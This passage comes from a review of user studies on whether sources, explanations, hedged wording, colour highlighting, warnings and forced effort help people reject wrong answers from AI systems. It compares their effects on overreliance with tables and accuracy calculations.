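The two experiments with working links also do not show whether any change in decisions would be an improvement. Li and Aral tested the same text with and without links, and Ding and colleagues did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were right. If links only made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, from a system that is usually right, correct decisions and overreliance would both rise, as they did with design B in the invented example.

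## Experiments on whether sources and explanations help people reject wrong answers

In several other experiments, people judged whether answers or claims were right. The material included trivia, encyclopedia facts, science articles and medical questions. Another experiment, on scholarly writing, measured how much people changed a text drafted by an AI system.

### Fact-checking with passages or explanations

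Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early experiment on fact-checking. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling people. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The other four groups had some help:

- ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia
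- a short explanation by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, of why the claim was true or false
- both the paragraphs and the explanation, with citations in the explanation
- two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. For every group, including those that never saw that explanation, the table divides the claims by whether it was right.

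| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people with the explanation were about as accurate as people with the paragraphs (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read the explanation did worse than people who had no help.

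The group given both the paragraphs and an explanation is the closest to readers of a cited answer. They had the evidence on the screen and spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they presumably read at least some of it. When the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had only the paragraphs (43% against 54%), although with 16 people in each group the gap could be due to chance. The opposing explanations reduced overreliance but lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when the single explanation was right, because ChatGPT could often write a convincing argument for the wrong side.

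### Sixteen people thinking aloud

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study in which 16 participants said what they were thinking as they worked. In June 2024, each used ChatGPT to answer three questions: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send as many messages as they wanted and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

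ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. It gave no answer in the remaining case. Participants agreed with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones. They were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 out of 7 on average) as in the right ones (5.97).

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up messages, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before. The other three answers changed from wrong to right, but in two of these cases ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

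Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the mistake by checking sources. But in four of the 30 cases in which people looked at sources, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

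Participants also said they relied more on answers with fuller explanations and less on answers that contradicted themselves. A sample of sixteen people is too small to establish how large these effects are, but Kim and colleagues used the comments to decide what to test on a larger group.

### The experiment with 308 people

In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers and came with a reply from "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their design and analysis plan before they collected data.

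Kim and colleagues varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether an explanation followed it, and whether three clickable sources appeared below. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including persuasive ones for the wrong answers, and the links came from Perplexity. The researchers gave participants no feedback and asked them not to search elsewhere.

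| Theta's reply | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

For correct answers, agreement and accuracy are the same thing. For wrong answers, agreement is overreliance.

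Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Each percentage in the table comes from 308 decisions, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly seven points. Adding sources to a bare answer reduced overreliance by ten points, well outside that margin. It also raised agreement with correct answers by six points, but that change is within the margin, as is the rise of almost five points in overreliance from explanations.

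The last row matters most for chatbots and search engines, because their cited answers normally contain an explanation as well as links. People accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers in this format, only slightly fewer than the 78.2% they accepted when Theta gave neither. Adding links to an explanation barely changed how often people agreed with correct answers. It reduced how often they accepted wrong ones by about six percentage points, though this difference may not be a real effect.

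The first row looks odd because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. Kim and colleagues took the questions from two children's books of strange facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. The wrong answer to such a question tends to sound more plausible than the correct one.

### The few who opened the sources

Participants opened at least one source for 28% of the answers that had sources but no explanation. When the answers also had an explanation, they did so for 25% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones. The drop is only suggestive (p = 0.09). Participants did not click significantly more often when the answer was wrong, which is when a click would have been most useful.

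Participants varied widely around these averages. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. Those 45 people account for 180 of the 318 occasions when someone opened a source. Rates were also low in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, fewer than 25% clicked on references or even pointed at them. By contrast, the participants who thought aloud had checked sources on 64% of the occasions when sources were available, perhaps because a researcher was listening.

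| | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No sources in the reply | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources in the reply, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't, and they were more accurate. But they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Opening a source may not fully explain their higher accuracy, because Kim and colleagues couldn't assign anyone to click. Careful people, or people who already doubted the answer, may have clicked more often and done better anyway.

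The table allows a rough estimate of how much opening sources contributed. With sources in the reply, overall accuracy on wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 27.4%. A quarter of the decisions made with sources came from people who had opened one. If these people would otherwise have scored 19.5%, their improvement accounts for 4.4 of the 7.9 points. The rest comes from people who saw the links but didn't open them, and their small advantage could be due to chance.

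### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. The one about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned the echidna.

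Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002) and about 73% of those with no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect but done little more. Although the arithmetic is simple, most participants either didn't work out that 213 million is less than two-thirds of 430 million or didn't act on it.

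Kim and colleagues found these contradictions rather than planting them, so the answers they compared were also to different questions. The answer about Brazil might have been easier to doubt even without the contradiction. Contradictions still plausibly explain participants' behaviour, because 19 of them wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that among people who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, about 41% had relied on a contradiction within the explanation.

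### Which format leads to the most correct decisions

Sources alone gave the lowest overreliance in the experiment, but a designer can't conclude from this that chatbots should drop their explanations. How many correct decisions people make depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is the system's accuracy, then

user accuracy = *p* × accuracy on correct answers + (1 − *p*) × accuracy on wrong answers

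With the experiment's percentages, this formula gives the following results for a system that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right nine times in ten.

| Format | User accuracy at *p* = 0.5 | User accuracy at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |
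| Any format, if users accept everything | 50.0% | 90.0% |

Sources alone beat sources combined with an explanation only when the system is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, people given only sources lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones. Companies are unlikely to knowingly release a search engine less accurate than that, so on this measure the combination is nearly always the better choice. It also beats an explanation without sources at every level of system accuracy, since people did better with it on both correct and wrong answers.

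A similar calculation from Si and colleagues' results gives a break-even point of 58% between paragraphs alone and paragraphs with an explanation. The close match is probably a coincidence, given the margins of error in both experiments, but in both, explanations help people use a good system and hurt them when the system is bad.

The choice could change if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a system that is right 90% of the time gives 1,000 answers. With sources alone, people would accept 68 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 239 of the 900 correct ones. With sources and an explanation, they would accept 77 wrong answers and reject 181 correct ones. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true for a question about mixing two medicines.

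People would probably behave differently if the system were more or less accurate, but the table assumes they wouldn't. Theta's users never learned how often it was wrong. Someone who had found a system right nine times in ten over months of use would presumably accept more of its answers and open fewer of its sources. They would make more correct decisions than the table predicts, but would also accept more of the wrong answers. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, a person who believed everything would do better at *p* = 0.9 than participants did with any of the four formats.

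### Why sources can raise trust and still reduce overreliance

Links slightly raised trust ratings in Li and Aral's experiment, while Theta's users accepted fewer wrong answers when they had links. These results need not conflict, since both effects appear in the data on Theta. Adding sources to bare wrong answers raised participants' average rating of how well Theta had justified them from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, but lowered agreement with those answers by ten points.

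Most participants saw three web addresses but didn't open them, and the answer looked better supported to them. One wrote that the answers "felt" more credible with sources. A minority opened a page, and some of them found that it differed from Theta's answer. Forty-five participants reported submitting a different answer when the sources conflicted with Theta's. Sources therefore raised the average rating through the majority who didn't click, and reduced the number of wrong answers accepted through the minority who did. Among wrong answers with sources, people who had clicked gave lower justification ratings (4.08) than people who hadn't (4.87), although they may have clicked because they were dissatisfied.

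People's confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43 when Theta's answer was wrong. This rise is harder to interpret, because participants who had read a source and rejected Theta's answer had good reason to feel confident.

The effect of links on decisions depends on the pages they lead to. Kim and colleagues examined the pages in their experiment and found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate, even when attached to wrong answers. The experiment was therefore close to a best case for links, because a reader who clicked on one under a false claim was likely to find the truth. A broken link would not have helped that reader, and a page repeating the falsehood would have reinforced it. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might even do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

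Other features of the experiment make it harder to say how large the effect would be elsewhere:

- The questions were hard and their wrong answers plausible. People who know something about a subject can reject some errors without any help.
- Half of Theta's answers were wrong, many more than a user of a current chatbot would expect on simple factual questions.
- Every participant saw some answers with sources and some without, which made the absence of sources conspicuous. Twenty-nine people said they had rejected answers because they had none. In a product that always shows links, readers wouldn't have that comparison.
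- Everyone received $3.75 whatever they answered, so an error cost them nothing.

### When a source seems to support the wrong answer

The pages Theta linked to usually contradicted its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what happens when the evidence is less helpful, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease from clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and made a final choice.

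Physicians in this experiment could not skip the sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then applied the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed, and separated the cases by whether the physician had judged at least one passage supportive.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
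|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the passages did not seem to support a wrong answer, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer. When a passage did seem to support it, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. So in nearly half of the cases in the lower row, reading the source did not expose the error and may have made it more convincing. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many such passages are about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that would settle the question.

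The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control how supportive the passages were. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged the passages more generously, in which case the judgement would partly result from the change of mind rather than cause it. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and some of the gain in accuracy may have come just from thinking about each question twice.

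### Passages beside the answer

One remedy for the low click rates is to put the evidence where people can see it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of supporting information in a checking task. They had an AI system extract details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. They then replaced some of its answers with plausible wrong ones, so that about 30% of the answers participants saw were false. One wrong answer, for example, gave a study's location as Canada instead of Scotland.

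Each of 162 people judged whether 15 answers were correct. A third of them could open the full article, and another third could open the three paragraphs that a simple word-matching program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The rest could open an explanation written by a language model, which they understood to be a second AI system checking the first. The researchers had actually instructed the model to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes disputed wrong answers anyway.

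| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with the explanation detected far fewer of the wrong answers than either other group, and this difference was clear. The estimates in the last two rows are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. By these estimates, overall accuracy was similar because people with the AI explanation made most of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers, while people with the three paragraphs made more of theirs by rejecting correct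 ones.

Participants said they trusted the articles, the paragraphs and the explanations about equally. But they trusted the first AI system more with the explanation (an average of 5.4 out of 7) than with the article (4.1) or the paragraphs (4.3). A questionnaire only about the explanations would not have shown this difference.

The three paragraphs worked best for simple facts. For answers that summarised a finding or listed several threats, accuracy was highest with the full article, though the difference from the three paragraphs was not statistically significant. Short excerpts caused a similar problem in the deposit example.

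People in this experiment caught many more errors than Theta's users did, even the Theta users who had opened a source. The task probably accounts for much of the gap. Irons and colleagues told participants to look for errors, and excluded articles for which a participant had not opened the supporting information. Participants could also settle every question from the article, because "correct" meant agreeing with it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to decide on their own to check it, and the page they open may be wrong.

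A citation can also lead to a calculation instead of a text. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. When users point at a figure in its answer, they see the steps that produced it: which visits the system selected, what it counted and what it subtracted. Two experiments, each with 90 people, tested these citations. In one, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the other, they rated wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with program code or no explanation. Both results are in the right direction, but participants only rated the claims and did not have to act on them. The second prototype also marks wrong claims in red, so people may have relied on the marking without studying the steps.

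### Matching every claim to its evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that answers questions about scientific papers, breaks both the papers and its answers into single claims, and matches the two sets. Readers can see which claims in an answer correspond to a claim in the papers and which have no apparent support. They can also see which relevant claims the answer left out, which an ordinary list of links does not show.

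Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers tried this system and a simpler one that showed a source passage for each highlighted sentence. They had about 20 minutes with each system to improve a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. The study measured reliance by how much of the draft each participant kept. A score of 1 meant no changes, and lower scores meant more rewriting.

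| | Simpler system | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.03 |

PaperTrail made people trust the language model less, but they kept just as much of its draft. With the simpler system, participants who trusted the model more also changed less of the text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06.

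Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute much of this to time and effort. Over half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and people found the screen cluttered. These are faults of a prototype, and a faster version might do better. But people who ask an AI system to summarise four papers often have a deadline too.

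The design of the task may also have weakened the effect. PaperTrail annotated the answers that participants received in the chat window, but the text they had to correct was a separate draft with no annotations. To benefit from the annotations, they had to notice that a doubtful claim in the chat also appeared in the draft. The measure of reliance was also flawed, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't count the errors in the draft or check how many remained. A participant who verified every sentence and found nothing to change would get the same score of 1 as one who read none of the draft.

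## Experiments on uncertainty cues, warnings and added effort

Many people in the experiments on sources never looked at the evidence available to them. Other designs try to change this by expressing doubt, warning the reader or making an answer harder to accept immediately. Any of these can reduce overreliance just by making people accept fewer answers overall. If a warning lowers the share of correct answers that users accept from 90% to 70%, and the share of wrong ones from 60% to 40%, the difference is still 30 points, and users have only become more sceptical of everything. A design that makes users more discerning has to widen that difference.

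### Hedged wording

The simplest cue is a phrase of doubt at the start of an answer, which is meant to prompt the reader to check it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers with links from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of the answers were wrong. One of these groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like..."). Three of the five researchers later ran the experiment with Theta.

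People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than people who saw only plain answers (74.8% against 80.9%) and were right more often (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but neither effect was statistically significant. The next table separates correct answers from wrong ones. Its figures are statistical model estimates from an analysis that Kim and colleagues call exploratory.

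| Answers shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

Within each group, a hedge widened the difference by only about four or five points. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points, but it also lowered acceptance of correct ones by 12. Because the hedges were random, they didn't indicate which answers to doubt, so any gain in discernment had to come from what people did after seeing them. Participants reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without.

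The first-person group also accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge (56%, against 67% in the plain group). Participants' comments suggest that first-person hedges led more people to doubt the system itself, which carries over to its next answer in a way that doubt about one question does not. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the system's own limits, compared with 7% of people who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for the plain group).

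A useful system would hedge mainly when it was wrong. But people accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge, so even if a system hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones, users would still miss many errors unless they learned over time to take hedges more seriously. The most accurate group in the experiment (74.2%) had no AI system and searched the web for nearly every question.

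Hedges had no significant effect on how often people opened the linked sources. Across the three groups with AI answers, participants opened at least one link for 31 to 35% of the answers. The statistical model's estimate for a typical participant is much lower, between 2.7% and 7.2%, apparently because a minority of frequent clickers raise the average. Participants said they had used what they read in the linked sources for 64 to 72% of the answers. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

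The exact wording of a hedge can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people would rely on an answer instead of looking it up. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". This effect is far larger than the one in the medical experiment, probably because the trivia task used no real model output and gave people little to judge by except the phrase. In a real cited answer, readers also have a fluent paragraph and a row of links to judge by, so a hedge may affect them less.

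### What models know and what readers think they know

A system can hedge in the right places only if it has some information about when it is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Then 301 people read answers and explanations without seeing these figures, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

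The researchers compared the models' confidence with the readers' in two ways. For calibration, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

If people are on average 80% sure of a group of answers and 55% of the answers are correct, the gap is 25 points. They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

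The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, only a little better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, probably in part because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly, and readers had no way of knowing that the set was unusually hard. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why readers were so much worse than the models at discrimination.

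In a second experiment, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. Readers' confidence rose as the wording changed from "I am not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". It also rose with length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. Readers' discrimination score was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest. Both scores are low partly because each version appeared regardless of how confident the model was. Extra length made answers more convincing whether they were right or wrong, much as explanations did in the experiment with Theta. This matters for cited answers, which often run to several paragraphs.

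Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied a low confidence score. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people might respond more strongly once they had learned that the wording was informative. When Warren and colleagues assigned confidence labels at random, perceived accuracy rose and fell with the labels about equally for correct and wrong answers.

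Participants judged the model's answers better when the wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

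### Colouring doubtful numbers and words

Highlighting can direct the reader to one number or phrase, whereas a hedge at the start of an answer applies to everything after it. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested highlighting on people choosing which car had more cargo space for its length. Its first experiment, with 90 people, showed why a cue might be needed. People using an AI search tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using an ordinary search engine, and were about as accurate on routine comparisons. For one car, however, the tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of ordinary search users.

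In the second experiment, 120 people made three choices with a different AI search tool. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw no colours. On the third choice, where the tool's first response was usually wrong, 26% of people without colours were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. These results are not directly comparable with those of the first experiment, because this tool ran on GPT-3 and the first ran on GPT-3.5. The newer model did not provide the probabilities needed for the colours.

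The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. The next table shows how many of the people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query then asked a meaningful follow-up question.

| | Second choice (answer usually correct) | Third choice (answer usually wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Colours | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

People with colours checked correct answers slightly more often than people without them, and checked wrong answers much more often. They were being discerning rather than generally sceptical, and ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed (4.1 out of 5 without colours, 3.8 with red alone and 4.0 with both colours). Users spent more time on the third choice, but the extra time was useful there.

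Spatharioti and colleagues made the conditions favourable, though, by putting the correct measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one about the third choice. The red marks therefore usually coincided with real errors, and asking again usually produced the correct answer. An ordinary search tool might repeat its mistake and mark it green.

It could do so because the colours depend on the probability of each token, or piece of text, which measures how likely the wording is, not whether it is true. A low probability may mean that the model is unsure of a fact or that several wordings would work equally well. Suppose that after "The landlord must return the deposit" a model gives "within" a probability of 40%, "no" (as in "no later than") 30% and "in" 30%. Whichever word it writes turns red because its probability is below 50%, although the deadline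 would be the same in all three versions. In the false penalty claim, "twice" could have a probability of 95%, and so be left unmarked, because the word appears in the guide that the model is summarising.

Spatharioti and colleagues avoided much of the problem with alternative wordings by colouring only numbers, though they acknowledge that token probabilities don't match errors perfectly. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong number because it is correct for something else, such as the cargo space with the seats up. Li and Aral based their colours on evidence from the web, which is closer to what a reader needs, but they measured only ratings of whole answers.

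### Standing warnings and answers left implicit

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlighting with a warning and with a design that withholds the final answer. Each of 400 people answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars from photographs. After each first attempt they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice. One group saw the advice as the model wrote it, and the other three saw a changed version:

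- The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.
- The highlighting marked words in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%.
- The implied answer argued for an option without naming it, or showed a calculation without its last step. People had to work out for themselves what the advice recommended.

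Bo and colleagues used the measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed, which count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. These are the results for the LSAT questions:

| Advice | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
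| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and implied answers both significantly reduced how often people adopted wrong advice. People also adopted correct advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. With highlighting, adoption fell by 18 points for wrong advice and 14 for correct advice, so most of the effect was general scepticism.

The drawback would be greater with a more accurate system. Based on the table's percentages, if 90% of the advice that people initially disagreed with were correct, they would respond correctly in about 64% of cases with unchanged advice, 70% with the disclaimer, 59% with implied answers and 53% with highlighting. Implied answers and highlighting would then do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a correct one.

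The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' overall score, the adoption rate for correct advice divided by the rate for wrong advice (p = 0.04). This improvement, on the LSAT questions, may be due to chance. The researchers compared each of three designs with unchanged advice, once for the LSAT questions and under three definitions of reliance for the jars. About one in 20 such comparisons would be significant by chance, and only one of these 12 was. The score can also be high when people reject most correct advice. A design that led people to adopt 10% of correct advice and 5% of wrong advice would score 2, higher than any design in the experiment.

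Participants were not supposed to consult outside sources, so they couldn't follow the disclaimer's advice. At most, it made them think again. Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

Leaving the answer implicit worked worst with the jars. When the advice was more accurate than people's own estimates, 91% moved at least slightly towards it if it was shown unchanged, but only 67% did if the answer was implied. When the advice was no better than their own estimates, the share fell from 85% to 57%. Bo and colleagues suggest that many people didn't think the final sum was worth doing. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, people who saw implied answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw it unchanged.

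All three designs made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people less confident. Confidence was a poor indicator of good decisions, though. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after people had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly (p = 0.02).

Other studies offer less support for standing warnings than the LSAT result does. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI systems that organisations offer to the public, such as an airline's chatbot. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues it examined. It describes a 2026 randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice.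 In a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Warnings about where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately across three kinds of task. The deposit tool could display the warning "This tool sometimes leaves out conditions when it summarises legal guides." The tenant would then know to check the page for missing conditions.

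The review also shows that researchers know little about what happens between a cue and a decision. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. When overreliance falls in a study that doesn't examine verification, it is often unclear whether people checked the answer or just rejected it.

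Companies may post warnings for legal protection, whether or not the warnings improve users' decisions, but that protection may be limited. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues add that companies that warn about their AI systems usually also advertise them, and the advertising may suppress the doubt the warnings are meant to raise.

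### Deciding first, waiting and writing

A product can also require some effort before users accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which Microsoft's review later recommended, on decisions about nutrition. These designs may require people to decide for themselves before seeing the system's suggestion, or make them wait for it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports that the designs reduced overreliance but often lowered usability and satisfaction.

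People who decide before seeing the system's answer can compare the two and notice a disagreement. A wait only gives them time to think, which they may not use. Both methods slow users down on every answer, including the correct ones. Suppose a search tool is right 90% of the time, and a 30-second wait lowers overreliance by ten percentage points. In 100 answers, ten are wrong and users accept one fewer of them, so they wait 50 minutes for each error they avoid. That would be reasonable before a medical decision but too long for most searches, which supports IBM's advice to add friction only at important points.

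Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment chose their own answer before seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, people who had reached a different answer still adopted wrong advice 56% of the time when nothing else prompted them to doubt it, so noticing a disagreement was clearly not enough to prevent overreliance. Overreliance might have been even higher if people hadn't answered first, but the experiment had no group that skipped that step.

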